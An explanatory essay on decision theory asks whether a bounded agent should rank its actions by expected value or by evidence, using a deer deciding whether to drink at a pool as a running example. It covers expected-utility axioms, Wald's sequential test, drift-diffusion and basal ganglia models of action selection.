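# Expected value or evidence: what a limited agent should rank its actions by

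## Two ways to rank actions

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program, should choose among its possible actions. Most versions of the theory assign a number to each action and recommend the action with the highest number, but theorists disagree about what the number should measure. The standard answer is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying how good each possible outcome would be by its probability and adding up the results. Another answer, which comes mainly from neuroscience and Bayesian statistics, is evidence. Bayesian statistics treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as data come in. The same action often ranks highest on both measures, which is probably why people switch between them without noticing.

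The choice of number matters most for a bounded agent, meaning one with limited time, memory, computation or data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s and wanted to replace the perfectly informed decision-maker of economic theory with a model of behaviour that real organisms could manage. Because a bounded agent has to act before it has finished thinking, it can only approximate the number it ranks actions by, so it needs to choose the right number to approximate.

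### Why a limited agent needs a common currency

Animals and people choose between things that have little in common, such as food and safety, or money and leisure. A common currency is the single quantity in which an agent compares such options. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, adds that the currency must carry magnitudes, so that the agent can represent how much better one option is than another as well as which is better. For some purposes an agent can do without a currency, and Sripada mentions fixed rules that link a situation to a response, habits that repeat an action in proportion to how often the agent has done it before, and rankings without magnitudes.

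These substitutes work less well as the number of goods grows. In what Sripada calls the "How else?" argument, even the trade-offs between two goods become very complicated to store without a shared scale, and harder still to revise when one of the goods changes. An agent that cares about 30 kinds of goods and keeps a separate exchange rate for every pair needs 435 rates. If one food turns out to be less nourishing than it seemed, 29 of those rates are wrong, whereas an agent with a currency corrects one entry. Bare rankings take up little memory, but they fail when outcomes are risky. An animal may know that a safe drink is better than running away and that running away is better than an attack, but that ordering does not determine how large a chance of attack it should accept for the drink.

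A bounded agent also has to decide when to stop thinking, and for that it must compare the cost of thought with the benefits of a better choice. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example in the 1960s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Someone who must bet on a remote digit of π would, on a strict reading of the theory, have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. To see that the computation is a waste, the person needs the computing cost and the prize on one scale. (Savage suspected that building the cost of thinking into the theory would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.)

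Not everyone accepts that a general currency exists. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) describe a university choosing between a stronger researcher and a stronger teacher. They argue that no higher scale of "academic quality" determines how many citations a point of teaching quality is worth. In their view, people use local yardsticks, called "covering values", and fall back on rankings when the yardsticks conflict, which makes their choices somewhat inconsistent. This is a serious objection to using one scale for all of life. It has less force against using a currency for a single decision, because a covering value is itself a currency within its own context, and because Walasek and Brown explicitly exclude choices between gambles, such as the example that follows, from their argument.

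### The deer at the pool

A deer is about to drink at a pool when it hears a rustle in the bushes. After the rustle, the chance that a predator is there is 0.05. The deer can drink or flee, and the payoffs are these:

| | No predator (probability 0.95) | Predator (probability 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 1 | −100 |
| Flee | 0 | 0 |

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely the agent takes something to be. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for the agent, with losses below zero. Expected value is the sum, over all the outcomes of an action, of probability times payoff. Where the payoffs measure how much the agent wants each outcome, economists and philosophers speak of expected utility instead. For the deer,

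expected value of drinking = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05

while the expected value of fleeing is 0. Ranked by expected value, fleeing wins. But drinking would turn out to be the better action with probability 0.95, and an agent that ranks actions by how probably each is the best one will drink. If a hundred deer in this position all drank, 95 of them would gain 1 each and five would lose 100 each, a net loss of 405.

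"Best" can mean two things here. Drinking is probably best in the sense that the deer would probably prefer to drink if it could see behind the bush. Fleeing is certainly best given what the deer can actually know, as the sum above shows. Two people who agree on every number in the table can therefore still disagree about whether "the evidence favours drinking", because they may be testing different hypotheses. If the hypothesis is "fleeing has the higher expected value", it already includes the payoffs, so ranking by evidence is the same as ranking by expected value. The two rankings can differ only when the hypothesis is about which action would turn out best.

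### Odds, evidence and three senses of the word

Odds are the ratio of the probability that a hypothesis is true to the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before an observation and posterior odds are the odds after it. The rule that connects them is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the observation if it is false)

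The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Good (1979) reports in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* that Alan Turing, whom he assisted in wartime codebreaking, called this ratio a "factor in favour of a hypothesis" and worked with its logarithm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a codebreaker could score each independent clue and keep a running total. Turing measured the total in bans (logarithms to base 10) and decibans (tenths of a ban). Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can detect.

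Suppose that before the rustle the odds of a predator at the pool were 1 to 190, and that a predator is ten times as likely as an empty bush to produce a rustle. The rustle raises the odds to 10 to 190, or 1 to 19, which is the probability of 0.05 in the table. In Turing's units, the deer's log odds for "a predator is there" started at about −22.8 decibans, and the rustle added 10, bringing them to −12.8. Drinking had an expected value of about +0.47 before the rustle, so the rustle reversed the ranking by expected value even though "no predator" remained far more probable than "predator".

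The log-likelihood ratio is what "evidence" ordinarily means in this literature, but writers on choice use the word for at least three different things.

One of them is support for the claim that a particular action is best. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander uses this sense in *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*, a 2021 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, where he suggests that separate processes in the brain submit evidence for the actions they favour, like bidders at an auction. A ranking of this kind uses the running total, including the prior odds. Using only the latest clue would be a mistake, since the rustle by itself counts against drinking while the total still favours it.

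Model evidence is the probability that a model gives to what the agent observes, averaged over whatever the model leaves unknown. UBC's lecture slides *Decision theory, model selection* illustrate it with a coin. One model fixes the chance of heads at one half, and a rival model allows any chance from 0 to 1, all equally likely beforehand. For a particular sequence of five tosses with three heads, the fair-coin model gives a probability of 1/32 and the flexible model gives 1/60, so the data favour the fair coin. For five heads in a row, the fair-coin model still gives 1/32, but the flexible model gives 1/6. Flexibility lowers a model's evidence when it spreads the model's probability over many sequences that did not occur.

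The deer has a model of its pool too. If a predator rustles 40 per cent of the time and an empty bush 4 per cent of the time, the model gives a rustle a probability of about 0.042 and silence about 0.958. In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) propose that value is the logarithm of model evidence. They call the negative of this quantity "surprise", so the rustle has a surprise of about 3.2 and silence about 0.04 (in natural logarithms). These figures don't take into account drinking, fleeing or the harm an attack would do. Model evidence can guide action only if the agent's preferences enter the model as expectations, as they do in active inference, the theory that Friston and his co-authors defend.

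Evidential weight is how much relevant information lies behind a probability, whichever way that information points. One deer may have reached 0.05 after hearing 20 rustles, one of which was a predator. Another may have heard 2,000, of which 100 were predators. Both have the same probability and the same expected value of −4.05 for drinking. But if the next rustle were a predator, the inexperienced deer's estimate would rise to about 0.095, while the experienced deer's would barely change. The economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight" in a sense close to this one, but Good, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, uses "weight of evidence" for the log-likelihood ratio.

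The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that evidential and causal decision theory both rank actions by expected utility but differ over which probabilities to use in calculating it. Despite its name, evidential decision theory therefore addresses a different question from whether to rank actions by expected value or by evidence.

### When the two rankings agree

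With two actions and two possible states of the world, one comparison decides which action has the higher expected value. The deer can err by drinking when a predator is there, which leaves it 100 worse off than fleeing, or by fleeing when the bush is empty, which leaves it 1 worse off than drinking. Drinking has the higher expected value only when the odds of safety exceed 100 to 1, the ratio of these two losses. The actual odds are 19 to 1, so the deer should flee. UBC's slides derive this rule for any pair of actions, and it shows exactly when the two rankings agree. If both errors are equally bad, the required odds are 1 to 1, and the action more likely to be best also has the higher expected value.

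Unequal stakes move the threshold away from even odds, and the rankings disagree when the probability lies between the two. For the deer, both rankings favour drinking if the probability of a predator is below 1/101 and fleeing if it is above one half, but they conflict anywhere in between. This range is narrower when the stakes are less unequal. In a table of losses from the same slides, a healthy patient loses 20 by having surgery, while a patient with lung cancer loses 10 with surgery and 50 without it. The stakes are therefore 20 against 40, so surgery has the higher expected value once the probability of cancer passes one third, and the rankings conflict only between one third and one half.

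Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, considers an animal in the deer's situation: it hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and an attack that the animal fails to escape does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. At that threshold, 99 flights in 100 are false alarms. The animal is behaving well, but an observer who scored it on how often it correctly guessed the source of the noise would conclude that something was wrong with it.

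Payoffs can also change while the evidence stays the same. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* notes that a hungry animal accepts risks that a satiated one refuses, because a meal is worth more to it. Similarly, if the deer is so dehydrated that a safe drink is worth 6 instead of 1, drinking has an expected value of +0.7, and the deer should stay even though the rustle is the same. Platt, Dayan and colleagues (2008), in *Neuronal Correlates of Decision Making*, list evidence about the state of the world and estimates of the value of outcomes as separate inputs to a decision.

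A third action can make the rankings differ in another way. Suppose the deer can also lift its head and watch, which has a value of 0.5 if there is no predator (it drinks a little later) and −1 if there is one (it gets a late start). Watching has an expected value of 0.425, the highest of the three. But it is never the best action, because drinking is better if the bush is empty and fleeing is better if there is a predator. Watching therefore has zero probability of being best and ranks last by that measure. Cautious and exploratory actions are often like this, which is a difficulty for the view that an agent with poor information should rank its actions by their chance of being best.

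There are four positions on what a limited agent should rank its actions by. Defenders of expected value think the agent should weigh every payoff by its probability, however roughly it has to estimate both, so the deer should flee. Others treat evidence as competing bids, where each part of the agent supports the action it favours and the agent does whatever has the most total support. A third group identifies value with model evidence and thinks an agent should act to make its observations fit its own model, which includes its preferences as prior beliefs. A fourth group stresses the amount of evidence and thinks an estimate based on little information should count for less than an equally favourable one based on a lot. On this view, a deer that has heard 20 rustles may have reason to act differently from one that has heard 2,000.

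## The case for expected value

People who rank actions by expected value give two main reasons. The first is that the rule gives good results in the long run. The second is that an agent with coherent preferences already ranks its options by expected utility, whether or not it ever does the calculation.

The first reason relies on the laws of large numbers. If an animal faces the same gamble many times, its average payoff will very probably be close to the gamble's expected value, so deer that drink after a rustle will lose about 4 per visit compared with deer that flee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* raises three problems with this argument. Many decisions, such as whom to marry, come up only a few times. The argument also assumes that the gambles are independent and that a win is worth the same however much the agent has already won, though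 a tenth prize of a million dollars usually matters less than the first. And however long the run, the average is only very likely to be close to the expected value. A more basic problem is that an attack on the deer's first visit may kill it, so that it never faces the gamble again. The case for expected value therefore depends mostly on the second reason.

### Utilities from preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the second argument its classic form. Their formula was the same as one that Daniel Bernoulli had proposed in the eighteenth century, but, as the HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains, they based it on an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. For the deer, drinking is a lottery with a 0.95 chance of a safe drink and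 a 0.05 chance of an attack. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, in a common modern version, are these:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
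- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when it gets the same thing, C, otherwise.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature scales.

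The deer's choice shows how the proof works. Its best outcome is a safe drink and its worst is an attack. Continuity implies that the deer is indifferent between fleeing and some lottery over these two outcomes, say one with a 100/101 chance of a safe drink and a 1/101 chance of an attack. Independence implies that replacing fleeing with this lottery doesn't change the deer's preferences. Both options can then be compared by their chance of a safe drink, which is about 0.990 for the lottery that replaces fleeing and 0.95 for drinking. The deer prefers the higher chance, so it flees. If a safe drink has a utility of 1 and fleeing has a utility of 0, the same indifference gives an attack a utility of −100, because 100/101 × 1 + 1/101 × (−100) = 0. The payoff of −100 therefore summarizes how much risk the deer would accept for a drink.

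Utilities summarise preferences, so they need not be proportional to money or calories. In Bernoulli's example, a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper should refuse. Both choices are consistent with the theorem, which takes the probabilities as given and does not show that either man wants the right things.

Not everyone accepts the axioms, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of a man attached to a machine with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up makes an electric shock imperceptibly stronger and earns him $10,000. He may reasonably prefer every setting to the one below it and still prefer 0 to 1,000, which violates transitivity. Savage (1972), however, reported in *The Foundations of Statistics* that when he noticed his own preferences were circular, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had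 contradicted himself, and he found it easy to reverse one of them.

### Probabilities from preferences

The deer isn't given any probabilities, but Savage showed, in a book first published in 1954, how to derive them too from preferences. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. His example is a man who is making an omelette with five good eggs and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The man can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away, and the consequences range from a six-egg omelette to no omelette.

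Savage uses a bet to find out which of two events a person considers more probable. The person holds a brown egg and a white egg, and wins a dollar if the one he names turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good. Savage also relies on what he calls the sure-thing principle. If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republicans will win the next election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrats will win, he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win.

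Savage proved from seven postulates of this kind that an agent's preferences determine a single set of probabilities and a scale of utilities, again unique apart from its zero and unit, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. The proof requires the agent to have preferences about some very strange acts. For every consequence there has to be an act that produces it in every state, so if universal bliss is a consequence, some act must bring it about even in states where a meteor has wiped out humanity. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate. A deer can satisfy all seven postulates while being certain that every pool is safe, even if predators wait at some of them.

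### Rules that no other rule beats

The statistician Abraham Wald reached a similar conclusion without starting from an agent's preferences between gambles. He compared decision rules, each of which specifies an action for every possible observation. Suppose the deer listens for a while before it acts, and that, as before, a predator rustles 40 per cent of the time and an empty bush 4 per cent of the time. The deer has four simple rules to choose from, with these average payoffs:

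| Rule | If there is no predator | If there is a predator |
|---|---|---|
| Always drink | 1 | −100 |
| Drink only after silence | 0.96 | −60 |
| Drink only after a rustle | 0.04 | −40 |
| Always flee | 0 | 0 |

A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Drinking only after a rustle is inadmissible because a deer would do better in both states by tossing a coin between "always flee" and "drink only after silence", which averages 0.48 when it is safe and −30 when it is not. Each of the other three rules has the highest expected value for some prior odds. Always fleeing is best when the odds of safety are below 62.5 to 1, drinking only after silence is best between 62.5 and 1,000 to 1, and always drinking is best above that.

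Wald's complete class theorem generalises this pattern. With finitely many states and under some technical conditions, every admissible rule maximises expected payoff for some prior probabilities. So if an agent's rule does not maximise expected payoff for any prior, another rule would do at least as well in every state and better in some. The theorem does not identify the correct prior, and it assumes some of what a sceptic might question, because each figure in the table is already an average over the chance of a rustle. In the preface to his second edition, Savage wrote that the study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, though he added that he did not mean this with mathematical finality.

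### How much evidence is enough

In this view evidence changes the probabilities, and the payoffs determine how much evidence the agent needs. The deer should drink only when its posterior odds of safety exceed 100 to 1, the ratio of its two possible losses. Since posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the condition becomes

likelihood ratio in favour of safety > 100 ÷ prior odds of safety.

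For other payoffs, the new ratio of losses replaces the 100. After the rustle, the odds of 19 to 1 become the deer's prior odds for whatever it observes next, so it needs an observation that favours safety by more than 100 ÷ 19, or about 5.3 to 1. In Turing's units that is 7.2 decibans. A spell of silence favours safety by 0.96 ÷ 0.6, or 1.6 to 1, so the deer needs four silent spells, which together favour safety by about 6.6 to 1. (This assumes that the spells are independent once the deer knows whether there is a predator. A lion that goes quiet when it stalks would make four silences much weaker evidence.)

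Savage derives the same kind of threshold for any choice between two acts whose payoffs depend on which of two hypotheses is true. He also shows that the likelihood ratio keeps all the information in an observation that is relevant to such a choice, and that no other way of using the observation can make one kind of error less common without making the other more common.

### What an observation is worth

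An agent can also calculate the value of an observation before making it. Suppose that after the rustle the deer can sniff the air. It will detect a scent with probability 0.9 if there is a predator, and with probability 0.1 if there isn't, because of old tracks. The next table splits the expected value of each action between the two possible results:

| | No scent | Scent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
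| Drink | 0.355 | −4.405 | −4.05 |
| Flee | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.95 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × (−100). If the deer doesn't sniff, it has to choose one row, and the better total is 0. If it sniffs, it can choose the better row in each column, drinking if there is no scent and fleeing if there is. Its expected value is then 0.355. The sniff is therefore worth 0.355, about a third of a safe drink, and the deer should be willing to sniff as long as any loss from sniffing is no greater than that. Perfect information would be worth 0.95, so no observation could be worth more.

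In 1967 I. J. Good published a proof that the value of a free observation is never negative. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the steps. For each action and each possible result, the agent multiplies the probability of the result by the expected utility of the action given that result. These products fill a table like the deer's, with a row for each action and a column for each result. An agent that ignores the observation can expect the largest row total, while an agent that uses it can expect the sum of the largest entry in each column. The second number can't be smaller, because the agent could still pick the same row every time. It is larger unless one row is best in every column.

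Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given many further facts. Both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, so Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer the second. Good answered that a gambler who uses the further facts can expect to do at least as well, and perhaps better. Others had found versions of this result before him. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved that people can expect to benefit from free knowledge. His note was published much later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. As Torsell shows, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson made a related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Savage had his own proof.

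The theorem assumes that the observation is free and that the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then chooses by expected utility. Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989) extends the result to observations that leave the agent uncertain about what it observed. The observation must also not change the situation it is about. A deer that lifts its head to sniff may attract the lion's attention, which could make sniffing worse than not sniffing. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's general conclusion clearly false.

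Even when all the conditions hold, the result shows only that free evidence is worth having on average. It can still leave a particular agent worse off. With probability 0.005, there is a predator but the deer smells nothing, so it drinks and suffers an attack it would have avoided by not sniffing.

### Sequences of actions

By this calculation, one more spell of listening is worth nothing to the deer. A single silent spell would raise its odds of safety to about 30 to 1, below the 100 to 1 it needs to stay, so it would flee whatever it heard. But four silent spells would lead it to stay. The deer therefore has to count what the first spell makes possible later when it decides whether to start listening.

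The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, does this for any sequence of choices. It defines the value V of a state s, which is the best expected total an agent can get from that state onwards:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate payoff from taking action a, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state will be s′, and Σ sums over all possible next states. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later payoffs. The equation still gives an expected value, but the payoff from an action now includes the value of the state it leads to.

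Suppose that each spell of listening costs the deer 0.02, that it has time for at most four, and that there is no discounting, so γ is 1. A predator doesn't attack while the deer is listening. The state is what the deer has heard so far, and the values come from working backwards from the last row:

| Silent spells so far | Odds of safety | Value of drinking now | Best action | Value of the best action |
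|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | −4.05 | Listen | 0.085 |
| 1 | 30 to 1 | −2.22 | Listen | 0.112 |
| 2 | 49 to 1 | −1.03 | Listen | 0.139 |
| 3 | 78 to 1 | −0.28 | Listen | 0.167 |
| 4 | 125 to 1 | 0.195 | Drink | 0.195 |

If the deer hears another rustle at any point, it should flee. Otherwise it should keep listening and drink after the fourth silence. The first spell of listening is worthwhile only because the deer can follow it with more. If each spell reduced the value of the outcome by 0.05, the whole plan would have a negative expected value and the deer should flee at once.

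Much of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, relies on the same equation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that classical dynamic programming solves it with a known model of the environment and updates every state in each sweep. Reinforcement learning instead estimates values from sampled experience, usually one state at a time. It can therefore handle problems too large for the classical method, but with weaker guarantees of reaching the right answer.

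de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, describes one such update. A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese. The cheese is better than the mouse expected, so the mouse raises its estimate of the sound's value by an amount that depends on the difference. De Font-Reaulx argues that in animals and people the reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, although no new reward signal has arrived. On this account evidence teaches the agent what things are worth, but the agent still tries to maximise expected value.

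### Coherence is not a procedure

One objection is that none of these theorems requires an agent to calculate anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls expected utility theory a minimal account of rationality, concerned with how an agent's attitudes cohere. A deer that flees from every rustle by reflex may choose exactly as the theory recommends at this pool without representing any utilities. The encyclopedia notes that the same preferences can also fit a description of an agent that does not maximise expected utility and whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Some critics add that it is circular to explain preferences by utilities inferred from those preferences.

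Savage accepted much of this. He used the postulates mainly to "police" his own decisions for consistency, as people use logic to check their beliefs. He thought it impossible to plan even a picnic by considering every possible policy, and recommended analysing small, artificially simple problems instead, though he could not give general rules for choosing them. He also suspected that treating calculation as one more act to decide about would lead to an infinite regress.

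The best reply is that a standard can be useful to an agent that can't fully meet it. The reflex works at this pool because the payoffs happen to justify it. When the deer is desperately thirsty, the same reflex becomes a mistake, and we can use expected value to explain why and work out how to correct it. But defenders sometimes claim more than this reply shows. Even if a perfectly coherent agent maximises expected utility, a limited agent may not do best by estimating expected utilities. Its estimates may be so poor, or take so long, that a crude rule gets better results. Whether they are depends on the particular agent and environment, and we can't determine that from the axioms.

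### When goals are unresolved

Completeness is the axiom that an agent with several goals is most likely to violate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. The other three are infinite value, risk aversion and imprecise probabilities (as in Daniel Ellsberg's choices between urns).

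Savage suggests testing for indifference by adding a very small bonus to one option and seeing whether the choice now goes that way. A university that can't decide between a strong researcher and a strong teacher will probably still be undecided after learning that the researcher has one more citation. If so, it neither prefers one candidate nor is indifferent between them, which the axiom rules out.

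Savage considered allowing for such gaps but guessed that the idea would prove a "blind alley", while admitting that only a serious attempt could settle the matter. Aumann (1962) made such an attempt in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developing a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming that an agent can compare every pair of options. We can picture such an agent as having several utility functions and preferring one action to another only when it has the higher expected utility under all of them. Suppose the deer hasn't settled whether a safe drink is worth 1, 6 or something in between. If the odds of safety are below about 17 to 1, fleeing has the higher expected utility under every function, and above 100 to 1 drinking does. At 19 to 1 the answer depends on the function, so the deer has no preference. Four silent spells would raise the odds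 to about 125 to 1, and the deer would then prefer to drink, even though it still wouldn't know how much it values a drink.

Defenders of completeness reply that an agent has to act anyway, and that gaps in its preferences can leave it worse off. The university might exchange the researcher with the extra citation for the teacher, and later exchange the teacher for an otherwise equally good researcher without the citation. Neither exchange goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a candidate it considers worse than the one it started with. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing the second exchange. So the argument shows only that an agent with unresolved goals needs to keep track of its past choices, not that it must rank everything. Such an agent can still use expected value to rule out some actions, but it needs another way to choose among the rest.

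## The case for evidence as competing bids

An agent that can't put all its goals on one scale still has to act. One proposal is to let its possible actions compete as hypotheses compete to explain data. Information arrives piece by piece, each piece supports one action or another, and the agent acts when one action has enough support. This suits a bounded agent mainly because it provides a procedure for choosing, which the axioms of expected utility theory do not. The procedure determines both when the agent should stop collecting information and what it should then do. It may also require little extra machinery, because a brain that already weighs noisy evidence to recognise sounds and faces could use similar circuits to choose actions.

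### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald, whose work on admissible rules supports expected value, also developed the best-known procedure of this kind. His sequential probability ratio test decides between two hypotheses when observations arrive one at a time:

1. Start a running total at the logarithm of the prior odds, which is zero if the hypotheses are equally probable.
2. After each observation, add its log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the observation favours the first hypothesis and negative if it favours the second.
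3. Accept the first hypothesis if the total reaches an upper threshold and the second if it reaches a lower one. Otherwise, make another observation.

If the agent tolerates an error rate of α in either direction, the thresholds are roughly plus and minus ln((1 − α) ÷ α). For an error rate of 10 per cent, they are 2.20 and −2.20.

*Properties of Neurons in External Globus Pallidus Can Support Optimal Action Selection* describes a task that suits the test. A trained rat hears a series of tones and then presses a left or a right lever, only one of which gives a reward. If the left lever is correct, each tone is low with probability 0.7 and high with probability 0.3. If the right lever is correct, it is the other way round. A low tone therefore adds ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85, to the total for "left", and a high tone subtracts the same amount. One run might go like this:

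| Tone | Pitch | Running total for "left" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 0.85 | Listen |
| 2 | High | 0 | Listen |
| 3 | Low | 0.85 | Listen |
| 4 | Low | 1.69 | Listen |
| 5 | High | 0.85 | Listen |
| 6 | Low | 1.69 | Listen |
| 7 | Low | 2.54 | Press left |

The odds in favour of the left lever are then about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 0.93.

Since every tone carries the same weight, the rat is in effect waiting for one pitch to lead by three tones. This takes 6.4 tones on average, and the rat presses the wrong lever 7.3 per cent of the time. In a simpler procedure, the race model, the rat would count low and high tones separately and act when either count reached a fixed number. If that number is six, the race takes 8.3 tones on average and the rat is wrong 7.8 per cent of the time. The race is slower partly because it doesn't use the difference between the two counts. After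 three low tones in a row, the sequential test stops, but the race needs at least three more. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved more generally in 1948 that, among all procedures with a given error rate, the sequential test has the shortest average decision time, a result Bogacz and Gurney (2007) cite in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*.

### Drift and diffusion

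If the observations come faster and each one is weaker, the running total moves almost continuously. The drift-diffusion model describes this limit. In a very short time dt, the total x changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

where v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence favours one option, and s is the size of the noise. The term dW is a random step with a mean of zero and a variance of dt. The agent chooses when x reaches +B or −B. If x starts at zero and v is positive, then

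error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2vB ÷ s²))

average decision time = (B ÷ v) × tanh(vB ÷ s²).

When v and s are both 1, a threshold of 1 gives an error rate of 12 per cent and an average time of 0.76. Doubling the threshold reduces the error rate to 2 per cent but increases the average time to 1.93. No threshold gives both the fastest and the most accurate choices, so the agent needs some way to decide how much an error matters compared with a delay.

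Experiments on monkeys suggest that brains do something like this. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which move together while the rest move at random, and looks in the direction of the shared movement. Bogacz, in *Optimal decision-making theories*, distinguishes three processes. Motion-sensitive neurons give a noisy reading of the dots, neurons that control eye movements add up those readings over time, and a third process checks whether the total is high enough to act on. He reports that the diffusion model fits the spread of reaction times better than the race model, but cautions that a good fit does not prove a model correct.

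### Choosing among many actions

With more than two hypotheses, no single test is best in the way that Wald's is for two. But there is a many-option version whose decision time approaches the minimum as the permitted error rate approaches zero. Bogacz and Gurney proposed that the cortex carries out this test together with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. If yᵢ is the accumulated evidence for action i, scaled by how reliable the evidence is, the logarithm of the probability that hypothesis i is true is

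Lᵢ = yᵢ − ln Σ exp(yₖ)

where Σ sums over all the available actions. The brain selects an action when its Lᵢ passes a threshold.

The second term measures conflict. Suppose three actions have totals of 3, 1 and 0, which gives the first action a probability of 0.84. If the second action's total rises to 2.5, the first action's probability falls to 0.60, even though its own evidence is unchanged. An agent with a threshold of 0.8 would take the first action before this change but wait after it.

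The output nuclei of the basal ganglia normally inhibit the regions that produce movement, and an action begins when the output for that action falls low enough. Bogacz and Gurney propose that this output is −Lᵢ. In their model, the cortex accumulates the evidence, and the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, sends a copy of it to the output nuclei as inhibition. The subthalamic nucleus and the globus pallidus together compute the conflict term.

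The proposal makes the unusual prediction that the firing rate of subthalamic neurons should rise exponentially with their input. Bogacz and Gurney derived this from the formula and the anatomy, and exponential curves then fitted recordings from two earlier studies well. But those studies measured how cells responded to injected current, so they don't show that the cells compute the conflict term while an animal is choosing. In simulations with ten options and a 1 per cent error rate, a tuned version of the model with a simplified globus pallidus took 545 milliseconds to choose, compared with 676 for the race model and 628 for a model by Usher and McClelland in which the options inhibit one another.

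The exact formula depends on the kind of noise in the evidence. *Sequential tests and biologically grounded multi-alternative decision making* (Caballero, Lepora and Gurney, 2011) replaced the original bell-shaped noise with a skewed distribution that can't go below zero, and its test needed about a tenth as many samples for the same error rate. A later version in *A probabilistic, distributed, recursive mechanism for decision-making in the brain* (Caballero, Humphries and Gurney, 2018) reproduced monkeys' choices in the dots task and matched neural activity in the sensorimotor cortex and the striatum.

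This is the strongest support for the view that brains choose by weighing evidence, but Bogacz and Gurney's model applies to a special kind of choice, a well-practised task in which the animal has already learned which action each stimulus calls for. The hypotheses are about which stimulus is present, they all start with the same probability, and the test counts all errors equally. A deer that used this test with a permitted error rate of 10 per cent would drink without first listening, because its probability of safety after the rustle is already 0.95.

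### A Bayesian theory of willpower

Scott Alexander applied the idea to a much wider range of choices in his 2021 post on Astral Codex Ten. He wanted to explain why people often fail to do what they believe they should. In his theory, three processes compete to decide what a person does: a prior in favour of staying still, a reward learner that favours whatever has brought the most reward in the past, and conscious reasoning about the right thing to do. Each submits "evidence" to the basal ganglia, which combine it and select the task that seems to have the highest value.

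A student might have a good argument for doing homework, but computer games have been much more rewarding in the past. The student plays games unless the argument becomes much stronger, for example because the teacher threatens to fail the student tomorrow. Alexander gives the same explanation for why some alcoholics stop drinking only after a disaster. The reward learner gives too much support to alcohol, so ordinary reasons to stop are not enough, but overwhelming ones may be. To illustrate the prior on stillness, he invites readers to wiggle a finger, wave an arm, jump up and down and roll on the floor, each for one second. He expects most of them to give up somewhere along the list, although every action takes the same time.

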